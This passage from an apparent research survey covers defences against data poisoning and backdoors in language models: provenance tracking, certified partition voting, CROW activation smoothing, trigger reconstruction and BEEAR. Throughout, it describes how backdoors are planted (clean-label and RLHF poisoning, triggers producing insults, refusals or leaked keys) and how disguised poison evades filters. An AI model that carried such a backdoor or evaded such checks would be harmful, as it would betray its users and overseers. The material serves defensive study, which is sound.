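However, hiding poison can weaken the attack. *TraceGuard* also tested attackers who knew how the filter worked and disguised their samples to evade it. In one attack, the disguise cut the filter's recall from 100% to 1%, but it also cut the ASR without any filter from 87% to 8%. In another, the disguise cut recall to 13% without weakening the attack, and the ASR after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16%.

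### Cruder poison and records of origin

Most attackers may not put in that much effort, and filters still work against cruder poison. In a control test, *Phantom Transfer* applied a word-frequency filter and a language-model judge to a standard backdoor dataset from earlier research. Both caught every poisoned sample, with false positive rates of 0% and 6% respectively.

Filters can miss poison that already circulates on the web. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied tools that opponents of AI use against the programs that collect training data. One of them, Poison Fountain, serves text and code with deliberate mistakes. Two thirds of its code samples were defective, but a public pipeline for cleaning code kept 93.6% of them, compared with 95.0% of real source code, because it checked format rather than correctness. Another kind of tool traps crawlers in endless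 generated pages, and a trivial change in punctuation raised the share of its output that survived cleaning from 16.4% to 91.9%. These tools don't plant backdoors, but a backdoor in well-formed code could pass the same checks.

Zhang and colleagues searched for the tools' output by its origin. Starting from three web addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit, they found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies many pretraining datasets. A developer can search this way only with good records of data provenance, meaning where each document came from, when it was collected and what has happened to it since.

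Such records reduce how much data a filter has to search. Suppose they let the developer in the earlier illustration set aside 98 million documents from sources that no outsider could have altered. A filter with a false positive rate of 5% would discard about 100,000 clean documents instead of 5 million. If one source turns out to be malicious, the developer can remove everything from it, including samples that no filter flagged.

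Records can also expose tampering that happens after a dataset is compiled. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research on two large image datasets that consisted of links. An attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of either for about $60 by buying expired domains that the dataset still pointed to. If the compilers store a digital fingerprint of each file, anyone who downloads the file later can check whether it has changed.

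Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, proposes that AI companies track all their training data in a tamper-proof way, so that an insider or hacker can't slip in unrecorded samples. The company could also keep the data to guide later audits of the model. The author suspected that frontier companies did no more than audit their finished models. Tracking would not stop an attacker from writing on a trusted site or corrupting a trusted contractor. Checks on the trained model give the developer a second chance to catch poison, although in *Phantom Transfer* they worked less well on models with a backdoor than on models with a general bias.

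### Limiting the influence of every sample

A defender can also reduce the effect of poison without finding it. Granziol's defence penalises a model during training if its loss is too sensitive to small changes in the input. In an image classifier with 2% of its data poisoned, a tenfold increase in the penalty cut the ASR from 82% to 7%, but accuracy fell from 81% to 75%. Training five times as long raised accuracy to 79% but also raised the ASR to 71%. In the kernel model this trade-off is unavoidable, because a stronger penalty always makes the model fit both clean and poisoned data less well.

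*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) offers a stronger defence, guaranteeing that a limited number of poisoned samples cannot change a given answer. The defender splits the training data into k parts that share no samples, trains a separate model on each part, and returns the answer that gets the most votes. To assign each sample to a part, the defender uses a hash function, a fixed rule that turns the sample's contents into a number. Because this number depends only on the sample, adding poison never moves a clean sample to another part. The same data must also always produce the same model, so Levine and Feizi fixed the sample order and random seeds.

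Adding or removing one sample changes one part, and therefore one model and at most one vote. In the worst case that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, then after ρ changes the winner still has at least n₁ − ρ and the runner-up has at most n₂ + ρ. The largest number of changes that cannot alter the result is

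$$\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

where t is 0 if a tie would go to the winner and 1 if it would go to the runner-up. The brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30. Changing 20 votes would make it 50 to 50, so the leading answer is safe against any 20 added samples if it wins ties, and any 19 if it loses them. Altering an existing sample counts as two changes, because it removes one sample and adds another, possibly in a different part. The same vote is therefore safe against ten altered samples, or nine if the leading answer loses ties. A 55 to 45 vote is safe against only five added samples, or four if the leading answer loses ties, and even a unanimous vote is safe against no more than 50.

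The defender needs neither trusted clean data nor knowledge of the trigger to use this guarantee. If the models split 70 to 30 after training on data that may contain up to 19 poisoned samples, removing those samples would not have changed the answer. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee covers backdoors as long as the trigger would not work without poisoned training data. The answer may still be wrong, because the guarantee only ensures that it is the one clean data would have given.

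The drawback is that each model learns from very little data. These are Levine and Feizi's results on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10:

| Parts | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Added or removed samples tolerated on half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None (under half were classified correctly) |

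For comparison, the classifiers in the spectral signatures experiments trained on all the data and were 92% to 93% accurate. More parts mean more votes and a higher possible margin, but with 1,000 parts each model learns from only about 50 images. Handwritten digits are easier to learn. With 1,200 parts of about 50 digits each, the vote was 95.9% accurate and, for half the test images, tolerated 448 changes to the training data.

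The defence also loses much less accuracy if the attacker can change only the labels. Every model can then learn from all the images, and the defender splits only the labels. With 1,000 parts, this version reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 392 changed labels.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) refines the method by using each sample in several models, in an arrangement that gives stronger guarantees. The original method counts any model trained on a poisoned sample as compromised, whereas *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses white-box access to calculate how much changed labels could affect the models. There may not be room for a fundamentally better approach. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true,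 partition voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible robustness, provided that its models need as little data as possible to learn.

### Voting with language models

This method suits pretraining poorly because language models need so much data. Souly and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens. Splitting that corpus into 100 parts would give each model 2.6 billion tokens, which at the same ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is enough for a model of 130 million parameters, a hundredth of the original size. Training 100 full-sized models on those parts would take about as much computation as training the original, but each would have far too little text. Giving each one 260 billion tokens of its own would take 100 times the data and computation. All 100 models would also have to run for every token of an answer.

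Splitting the training data into fewer parts might help in practice. The guarantee assumes that one poisoned sample is enough to control a model, but in the pretraining experiments even a simple backdoor took more than 100. If it takes 250, an attacker would need at least 1,500 poisoned documents to control six of ten separately trained models, the smallest majority. This extrapolation comes with no guarantee, and each model would still have only a tenth of the text.

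Fine-tuning is more promising, because a pretrained model can learn a task from few examples. But the original guarantee applies to a single label. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) describes two problems with extending it to text. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a single changed token can alter everything that follows. Text also allows so many possible answers that models may rarely vote for the same one, even when their answers mean much the same thing.

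Ghitu and Wicker deal with the first problem by having the models vote on one token at a time, with all of them continuing from the winning token. For the second, they distinguish two guarantees. Stability means the attacker cannot change the text at all, while validity means the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output. Validity is often easier to guarantee. Suppose 70 models vote for one harmless token, 30 for another and none for a harmful one. An attacker can tie the two harmless tokens by changing 20 votes, but must take 36 from the leader for the harmful token to win outright, which leaves the others with 34 and 30.

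Their largest test concerned an agent that chooses among 150 software tools. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. In the median test case, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different tool. Training and deploying all 500 models took less than two hours on one graphics processor, but running them one after another raised the response time from 0.3 seconds to 150. Running them all at once would bring it back down, given enough hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made responses about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

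The guarantees for free text were much weaker. With 20 models trained on human preferences between chatbot answers, the basic method guaranteed that an average of about six tokens would stay unchanged if one sample was poisoned, and less than one token if nine were. The validity guarantee covered 20 to 25 tokens against one poisoned sample, and eight or nine tokens against nine samples.

Voting can also help where the guarantee no longer applies. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than the guarantee covers with 20 models, using an attack that made a model bring up a chosen subject. Across three models and four subjects, the attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model, but never more than 5.7% against the vote. However, each model on its own showed the behaviour less than half the time, and a vote tends to suppress behaviour that most of its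 members don't show, so a backdoor that works on nearly every triggered prompt would be a harder test.

These guarantees cover only the data used after pretraining. The 500 tool-calling models started as copies of the same pretrained model, so a backdoor already in that model could control all 500 votes.

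## Smoothing abnormal activations

A company can try activation smoothing on a downloaded model that already contains a backdoor. The method requires white-box access, further training and a little clean data, but not the poisoned samples or the trigger. It relies on the observation that activations change gradually from layer to layer on clean inputs, but tend to jump when a backdoored model's input contains the trigger.

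Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. The model converts each token into a vector called an embedding, and each layer adjusts that vector before passing it on. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers. Researchers can measure how much a layer changes a vector's direction by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the vectors before and after the layer. It is 1 if the direction stays the same and 0 if the vectors are at right angles. A layer that changes (1, 0) to (1, 0.1) gives a similarity of 0.995, and one that changes it to (1, 1) gives 0.71.

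*CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025) compared a clean and a backdoored version of Llama-2-7B on prompts with and without a trigger. In the clean model, the similarity between consecutive layers was about the same for both kinds of prompt. In the backdoored model, the trigger disrupted this similarity in the early and middle layers, most of all between the embeddings and the first layer. The researchers suggest that the model overfits the few poisoned samples, learning them as a special case. The comparison used one trigger word and two planted behaviours, so it doesn't show that every backdoor has this effect.

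### Forerunners in image models

Similar defences existed for image classifiers. A layer of such a network consists of channels, each responding to some pattern in the image. Min and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Zheng and colleagues, who measured how much each channel's output changed when a trigger appeared. The channels that changed most tended to have a high Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which a function can magnify the difference between two inputs. For example, a channel that computes 3a + 4b has a Lipschitz constant of 5, because moving the point (a, b) by a distance of 1 can change the output by up to √(3² + 4²) = 5.

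A defender can estimate these constants from the weights alone and prune (remove) the channels where they are unusually high, without any data or knowledge of the trigger. But a channel may also be sensitive because it does something useful, and pruning it then lowers accuracy.

Activation clipping keeps every channel but puts a ceiling on its output. Suppose a channel never exceeds 4 on clean images but reaches 30 when the trigger is present. A ceiling of 4 reduces the 30 to 4, so the trigger loses most of its influence through that channel. The defender needs some clean images to set the ceiling. A backdoor that works through many moderately high activations could stay below the ceiling.

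### How CROW works

CROW, the method of Min and colleagues, neither removes nor caps anything. It fine-tunes the whole model on a small set of clean samples with an extra penalty for abrupt changes between layers. For a text of T tokens and a model of N layers, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{cons}}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{l=2}^{N}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-\cos\big(h_t^{(l)},\,h_t^{(l-1)}\big)\Big)$$

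where h_t^(l) is the activation of token t after layer l. This consistency loss is zero if no layer changes the direction of any activation. As written, the sum starts at the second layer, so it doesn't directly penalise the step from the embeddings to the first layer, where the disruption was largest.

The defender has no triggered prompts to train on, so CROW makes a substitute by altering the embeddings of clean text in whatever way disturbs the layers most. It computes the gradient G of the consistency loss with respect to the embeddings, then shifts every number in them by a fixed amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

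$$H_{\text{adv}}^{(0)}=H^{(0)}+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(G)$$

Here H^(0) contains the embeddings of all the tokens. The model processes the altered embeddings, which gives a second, usually higher consistency loss, L_cons^adv. The quantity that training minimises is

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{LM}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}}$$

where L_LM is the ordinary language-modelling loss on the clean text and α sets the weight of the penalty. The first term keeps the model able to write normally. Without it, training could lower the penalty by making the layers do nothing. With α = 0 the method becomes ordinary fine-tuning on clean data.

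Here is one training step with made-up numbers. The model reads a clean instruction and its answer, with a language-modelling loss of 1.2 and a consistency loss of 0.15. One token's embedding begins with 0.30 and −0.20, and the gradients for these numbers are 0.7 and −0.02. The training procedure shifts every number in the embeddings by ε = 0.1 in the direction of its gradient's sign, regardless of the gradient's size, so these two become 0.40 and −0.30. The model then processes the altered embeddings, and the consistency loss rises to 0.20. With α = 5.5, the total loss is 1.2 + 5.5 × 0.20 = 2.3. The training procedure changes the weights slightly to lower this total, discards the altered embeddings and moves on to the next batch.

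### Does smoothness stop a trigger?

Min and colleagues justify the method by an argument about amplification. A trigger changes the input, and each layer can magnify the resulting disturbance in the activations. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most ζ, a disturbance of size δ at the input can grow to at most

$$\zeta^{N}\,\delta$$

after N layers. Small differences in ζ matter a great deal in a deep model. Over 32 layers, a factor of 1.1 per layer multiplies a disturbance about 21 times, while a factor of 1.01 multiplies it only about 1.4 times. If CROW could bring every layer's constant close to 1, no small disturbance at the input could become a large one at the output.

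The weak step is the claim that a layer which barely changes its input must have a constant near 1. A simple function shows why this doesn't follow:

$$f(x)=x+0.01\,\sin(1000x)$$

It never moves a number by more than 0.01. But it leaves 0 where it is and takes 0.001 to about 0.0094, which makes the gap between them more than nine times as wide. Small movements guarantee something weaker. If a layer moves each of two activations a and b by at most τ, then

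$$\|f(a)-f(b)\|\;\le\;\|a-b\|+2\tau$$

so the gap grows by at most 2τ per layer, or 64τ over 32 layers. For this to limit a backdoor, the layers must make only small movements on the triggered prompt as well as on the clean one. A backdoored model can be perfectly smooth on clean text and still jump when it meets the trigger, and the defender has no triggered prompts on which to measure or penalise the jump.

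The altered embeddings are meant to fill this gap. For a small ε, the loss on them is approximately

$$L_{\text{cons}}\big(H^{(0)}+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(G)\big)\;\approx\;L_{\text{cons}}\big(H^{(0)}\big)+\epsilon\sum_i |G_i|$$

where the sum runs over every number in the embeddings. Training therefore penalises two things, the changes between layers on clean text and the speed at which those changes would grow if the input were slightly different. This makes the model smooth in a small region around each clean sample. A real trigger usually lies outside that region, because it adds or replaces whole tokens. Whether the smoothness extends to it is a question for experiments.

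In one such experiment, Min and colleagues removed the perturbation and penalised inconsistency on unaltered clean text. For a backdoor that made Llama-2-7B insult the user after an invented word, this cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 65% to 1.6%, compared with 0.5% for the full method. For a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests, the ASR fell from 94.5% to only 49% without the perturbation and to 19.6% with it. When the trigger for refusal was a phrase, the ASR was 13.3% without the perturbation and 0.5% with it. The perturbation therefore mattered most for refusal. Smoothness on clean text had a larger effect than the argument above would suggest, perhaps because fine-tuning for it changes weights that the backdoor also uses.

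The researchers also tried using only a penalty that aligned the original and altered embeddings. The refusal backdoor's attack success rate was still 98%, so constraining the input alone is not enough.

### Results on the original models

Min and colleagues tested CROW on five open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters: two sizes of Llama-2, two of CodeLlama and one of Mistral. They planted the backdoors with 500 poisoned instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset of 52,000 instructions and answers. The triggers included an invented word, a phrase, a statement of the current year, and all three at once. To remove the backdoors, they trained each model for five passes over 100 clean Alpaca samples, using LoRA, a technique that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Each run took between 2.2 and 3.8 minutes on one A100 graphics processor.

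The team measured utility with MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions whose answers another language model marks out of ten. The table compares the backdoored models before any defence, after ordinary fine-tuning on the 100 clean samples, and after CROW. The first four rows are for Llama-2-7B and the last is for CodeLlama-7B.

| Planted behaviour | Trigger | ASR: no defence | ASR: fine-tuning | ASR: CROW | MT-Bench: no defence | MT-Bench: fine-tuning | MT-Bench: CROW |
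|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | One word | 65.0% | 21.7% | 0.5% | 2.72 | 5.35 | 3.80 |
| Insults | All three | 63.3% | 26.1% | 2.1% | 2.80 | 5.15 | 3.80 |
| Refusals | One word | 94.5% | 98.5% | 19.6% | 4.35 | 4.65 | 4.15 |
| Refusals | All three | 82.2% | 46.4% | 2.4% | 4.40 | 4.66 | 4.27 |
| Unwanted code | One word | 63.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 3.00 | 4.76 | 3.95 |

CROW greatly reduced the ASR in every row. The worst case shown was refusal after one word, where raising α by 1 brought the ASR from 19.6% to below 3%. The paper gives no utility score for that run. Four of the 30 results for insults and refusals on Llama-2 and Mistral are above 5%, although the paper states that CROW consistently brings the ASR below that level. The highest is 25%, for refusals on Llama-2-13B when all three triggers were present.

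The refusal backdoors are the most informative test of CROW's consistency penalty. Fine-tuning on clean data alone removed most of the code backdoor, which left little for CROW to improve. But fine-tuning alone failed completely against the refusal backdoor with a one-word trigger, so almost all of CROW's improvement there must come from the penalty.

CROW also worked against two backdoors triggered by the mention of a particular politician. The attack success rate fell from 38.1% to 0.6% for one and from 89.1% to 3.5% for the other, and the MT-Bench scores rose slightly.

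### The cost to utility

The rise in MT-Bench score from 2.72 to 3.80 is a poor measure of CROW's effect on a model, because the backdoored model started with a very low score and ordinary fine-tuning on the same 100 clean samples raised it to 5.35. CROW scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning in all 32 of the CROW paper's comparisons, which cover every model and attack tested. This evidence suggests that the clean samples repaired the model and the consistency penalty undid part of the repair.

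*TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) reports a similar problem in research on image classifiers. Some fine-tuning defences seemed to make poisoned models more accurate in a popular benchmark. The benchmark had trained those models with a learning rate that never fell, which left them less accurate than they should have been, so any further training helped. The same defences also raised accuracy by an average of 1.84 points in models that had never been poisoned. When the researchers corrected the training schedule, the defences lowered the clean models' accuracy by 0.78 points.

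Xu and colleagues recommend putting a "never-poisoned twin", a model trained in the same way but without the poison, through the same defence. For CROW, this would be a copy of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on the same instructions with their proper answers. Min and colleagues applied CROW to a clean Llama-2-7B to test it against jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model comply with harmful requests). The jailbreaks' success rate fell from 63% to 29% with α = 11. But they reported no utility score for this model, so it is unknown how much utility, if any, a clean model loses under CROW, and many defenders would be using it on a model that turns out to be clean.

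### Choosing the weight of the penalty

The defender has to choose ε and α. Changing ε made little difference in the original tests, and Min and colleagues recommend 0.1. α is harder to choose. On CodeLlama-7B, raising it from 0.5 to 5.5 lowered the ASR from 4.4% to 0.9%. At 7, the ASR was zero, but the MT-Bench score had dropped from 3.95 to 3.50. At 11, the MT-Bench score was 3.23.

Min and colleagues chose α by experiment, using 5.5 against backdoors that produce insults or unwanted code and 11 against those that produce refusals. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can measure how much utility falls as α rises, but not how much the attack success rate falls. At 5.5, a refusal backdoor may survive, while 11 makes the model worse, perhaps unnecessarily.

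A defender could plant a test backdoor in a copy of the model and raise α until the backdoor disappears. But the value that removes one planted behaviour may be too low for another, as the difference between insults and refusals shows. The defender would have to test the behaviours they fear most, and even then the real backdoor might be harder to remove.

### Tests by other researchers

Other teams have since tried CROW on newer models, with mixed results. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) reports that CROW cut the ASR from 95.2% to 7.2% for an ordinary backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests.

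Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, tested CROW on Google's Gemma-3-4B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. They used the original code with 100 clean Alpaca samples, the recommended learning rate and ε = 0.1. Each backdoor had an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 97.5% before the defence. The table shows the ASR after CROW.

| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B |
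|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | Invented word | 1.5% | 10.5% |
| Insults | Statement of the year | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Refusals | Invented word | 24.5% | 92.5% |
| Refusals | Statement of the year | 1.5% | 93.5% |
| Secret key inserted in code | Invented word | 2.5% | 95.5% |
| Secret key inserted in code | Statement of the year | 0.0% | 87.0% |

On Gemma, CROW removed most of the backdoors but lowered the average score on standard benchmarks by 14.8% relative to the backdoored model. In the results for insults, scores on general knowledge fell by at most 1.5 points and scores on common sense rose by 2 to 3 points. But on GSM8K, a test of mathematical word problems, Gemma lost 17 to 27 points in all six cases. The share of harmful requests it answered harmfully rose by almost 20 points on average, though the rise varied widely between attacks. A general score like MT-Bench might not show such specific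 damage.

On Qwen the benchmark loss was only 4.5%, but four of the six backdoors survived almost intact. This may be partly because Kim and colleagues used α = 5.5 against refusals, half the value Min and colleagues had used. The same settings still did considerable harm to Gemma. A given α apparently varies in strength between models, which makes it even harder to choose one without knowing the attack.

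Ordinary fine-tuning in the same study lowered Gemma's mathematics score much less, by 9 points at most. But Kim and colleagues trained CROW at five times the learning rate, so the consistency penalty may not have caused the whole difference.

### Backdoors that don't make activations jump

Some backdoors may not produce the jump. In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of poisoning a dataset. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to a sample and changes its label, for example by labelling a negative film review as positive. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to positive reviews, so every label stays correct, but the model still learns to associate the trigger with "positive".

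The team tested dirty-label and clean-label attacks on Llama-3.1-8B with three datasets and three types of trigger. CROW cut the average attack success rate from 98% to 16% for dirty-label attacks, but only from 95% to 91% for clean-label attacks. BEEAR, a defence that also perturbs activations but trains against a named unwanted behaviour, also did little against clean-label attacks.

To find out why, Zeng and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break an activation down into many features, few of which are active at once. They compared a clean and a poisoned model on text with and without the trigger, and examined the 60 features that contributed most to the planted behaviour. Some features became active only when the poisoned model read the trigger. One of these had an average activation of 14.1 in that case and no more than 0.5 in the other three combinations of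 model and text. In Gemma-2-9B, the dirty-label attacks relied on 27 to 35 such features. The clean-label attacks relied on only 10 to 16, and relied more on features that were already active in ordinary text and became stronger with the trigger.

This would explain the results. Training can suppress a feature that has no other use without hurting the language-modelling loss, but suppressing one needed for the model's ordinary work would raise that loss, so training would tend to preserve it. The explanation remains tentative because the researchers did not measure what CROW did to the features.

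An attacker who knows about CROW could also try to make a backdoor whose activations change smoothly. Min and colleagues did not test such a backdoor. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026) reports that an attack not adapted to CROW still succeeded on more than 80% of triggered inputs after CROW was applied.

### Correcting activations while the model runs

A defender can correct abnormal activations each time the model answers, instead of retraining it. Zeng and colleagues tried this to test their explanation. They selected the features whose activity on incoming text differed most from their activity on a small clean sample, then set those features to the values they had in a reference model. Activation clipping is similar, but it caps the values of channels instead of replacing the values of features.

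With the original pretrained model as the reference, the method brought the average attack success rate (ASR) on Llama-3.1-8B to at most 8.1% for dirty-label attacks and 9.6% for clean-label ones on each dataset. Accuracy fell by up to about four points. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the ASR reported for each attack is the lowest the method reached without losing much accuracy, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't pick the setting that produced it. The reference must also be free of the backdoor, so the method offers little help if the poison entered during pretraining.

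In *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation*, Zhong, Xu and Naseem (2026) propose Contrastive-Selective Activation Decomposition and Steering (CS-ADS), which needs neither a reference model nor a safety dataset. It adds a correction to the activations during generation to steer the model away from the planted behaviour. Such a correction normally comes from comparing benign activations with poisoned ones, but a defender with only a backdoored model may have no purely benign activations. CS-ADS builds on the idea that different pairs of prompts can contain the same benign meaning in different proportions, even if the backdoor affects all of them.

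In a simplified example, one activation has three parts benign meaning and one part backdoor, and another has one part of each. Subtracting the second from the first leaves two parts benign meaning and no backdoor, which gives a direction to steer in. The parts of a real activation aren't known, so the method has to estimate them. Zhong and colleagues report that it was effective against several recent attacks, and in some cases more effective than steering based on a dataset. Kim and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

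*Unmasking Backdoors* (Das, Chen and Bhuyan, 2025) describes a defence for smaller text classifiers. The defence looks for single tokens that dominate the model's attention and gradients, and misspells them before the model gives its answer.

Claims about steering need particular care, because a small change in wording can be mistaken for removal of the backdoor. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, a LessWrong post, describes tests that count an attack as successful only if the model produces one exact sentence. A model that begins its unwanted refusal with "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry" then counts as repaired. When the tests also covered reworded versions of the behaviour and usefulness on normal inputs, the apparent effectiveness of one removal technique fell from 95% to 46%, and another's fell from 30% to 1%.

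## Erasing hidden triggers from a trained model

A defender who knew the trigger could erase a backdoor with ordinary fine-tuning. They would insert the trigger into clean samples, keep the proper answers, and train the model on both versions of each sample:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{(x,\,y)\,\in\, D_{\text{clean}}}\Big[\ell\big(f(x;\theta),\,y\big)+\ell\big(f(x\oplus t;\theta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

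Here x ⊕ t is the input x with the trigger t inserted. Suppose there are 100 clean samples, and the loss is again 0.1 on a sample the model fits well and 5 on one it fits badly. A model that still responds to the trigger has a total loss of 100 × 0.1 + 100 × 5, or 510. A model that ignores it has a total loss of 20, so training favours removing the backdoor.

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in agents and then trained the agents to respond harmlessly to the same triggers. The planted behaviour disappeared in 37 of 40 runs, and in the other three it survived on only 1% to 2% of triggered inputs.

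But the defender usually doesn't know the trigger, so they can only fine-tune on clean data, which is the first term in the sum. Both models in the example have a loss of 10 on that term, so training does not favour the one without the backdoor. Fine-tuning may still weaken a backdoor by changing weights it depends on, but the results are erratic.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, fine-tuned all the weights of backdoored Llama-2-7B and Qwen3-8B models on 128 clean samples. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 69% in 10 of the 16 combinations of model, trigger and planted behaviour. It fell below 10% in only three, all of which used a style of wording as the trigger. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, found that clean fine-tuning of Mistral-7B cut the ASR to 1.6% when the trigger was a single word, but left it at 100% when the trigger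 was a paragraph.

How the defender fine-tunes also matters. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, argue that LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, is especially bad at removing backdoors because its updates are too weak. They measure an update's strength by its singular values, which determine how far it can move the activations. Large learning rates help remove backdoors, but Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, complain that some earlier defences worked only with unrealistically large ones.

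To do better than clean fine-tuning, a defender needs something to use in place of the missing trigger.

### Reconstructing the trigger

One option is to recover the trigger from the model itself. *Neural Cleanse* (2019), by Wang and colleagues, does this for image classifiers. For each label c, the method searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier give that label to any image:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\;\sum_{x}\ell\big(f\big((1-m)\odot x+m\odot p\big),\,c\big)+\lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

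The mask m sets how strongly the patch covers each pixel, p is the pattern on the patch, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The first term is small when the patch produces the label c, and the second when it covers little of the image.

Suppose a defender looks for the smallest patch that makes a classifier assign a given label to any image, and repeats this for each of its ten labels. For nine labels, the patch covers about 100 pixels, but for "bird" it covers only 9. A patch that small suggests that someone has planted a backdoor. The defender then treats the patch as the real trigger, adds it to clean images, keeps their correct labels and retrains the model on them.

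Searching for a trigger this way is much harder in language models. Pixels can change gradually, so a defender can use gradients to improve a candidate patch, but tokens are discrete. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁵⁴ different triggers of 12 tokens, and the trigger may be anywhere in the prompt. A defender can also try each label of a ten-label image classifier in turn, but can't list every text an attacker might want a chatbot to write.

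*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested how much these obstacles matter, using two versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat that complied with harmful requests when a 12-token trigger was present. One was trained with the trigger at the end of the prompt and the other with it at the start. The defence searched for a string that made the model comply when added to the end of the prompt, then trained the model to refuse despite that string.

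When the search used the right length and position, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 90.8% to 6.6%. A search for only three tokens left the ASR at 41.7%. When the real trigger was at the start, the rate was still 79.2% even after the 12-token search. Each 12-token search took more than 20 hours on a server with eight H100 GPUs.

Other researchers have made the task easier by assuming that the defender knows more about the attack. In a 2024 competition to find triggers in language models, the organisers told participants where the triggers were and how long they were. *Simulate and Eliminate* uses gradients to learn a string of artificial embeddings that stands in for the trigger, then trains the model to ignore it. Zeng and colleagues point out that this method relies on knowing the trigger's position, and Kim and Lee note that it requires knowing part of the attacker's intended output.

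A reconstruction can also fail in a way the defender can see, by producing a large, diffuse trigger. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) describes a method for classifiers that trains the model to ignore the recovered trigger only if it is compact, and otherwise falls back on clean fine-tuning. This avoids training against a false trigger; such training left the ASR unchanged in the paper's tests.

### Simulating the trigger's effect

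BEEAR, a method by Zeng and colleagues, searches for the trigger's effect on activations instead of the trigger itself. The researchers compared activations with and without the trigger in six backdoored models and found that, in each model, the trigger moved the activations of different prompts in roughly the same direction. A defender may therefore be able to imitate the trigger's effect by adding one fixed vector to the activations. Gradients can guide the search for this vector because activations can vary continuously.

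The method alternates between two kinds of optimisation. The inner one keeps the model's weights fixed and searches for a single shift δ that makes the model misbehave on every prompt in a set of harmful requests:

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\delta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\ell\big(f(x_i;\theta,\delta),\,y_i^{\text{bad}}\big)-\ell\big(f(x_i;\theta,\delta),\,y_i^{\text{safe}}\big)\Big]$$

The loss falls when the shift makes the unwanted answer more likely and the safe answer less likely. Zeng and colleagues added the shift to the activations of the last five tokens at the ninth of the model's 32 layers.

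The outer optimisation keeps the shift fixed and trains the weights to give the safe answer despite it:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f(x_i;\theta,\delta^{*}),\,y_i^{\text{safe}}\big)+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell\big(f(x_j;\theta),\,y_j\big)$$

The second sum runs over ordinary questions and answers, which preserve the model's utility.

Suppose a model begins its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" 1% of the time. The inner search finds a shift that raises this to 90%. The outer training then adjusts the weights until the model refuses even with the shift in place. The next round starts with a new search, because another shift may now work. The defender can't measure the ASR, so Zeng and colleagues stopped training when the model's score on MT-Bench, also used to measure utility for CROW, stabilised.

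CROW searches for the perturbation that disturbs the layers most, while BEEAR searches for a shift that produces a behaviour the defender has specified. In the tests below on seven chat models, the defender specified it with the single word "Sure". The safe answers were the backdoored model's own refusals when the trigger was absent.

Some of these models had learned the backdoor through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers. An attacker can poison this process by rating harmful answers highly when the trigger is present. The table shows the ASR before and after BEEAR. The chat models were judged by whether their answers contained typical words of refusal.

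| How the team or an earlier one planted the backdoor | Trigger | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
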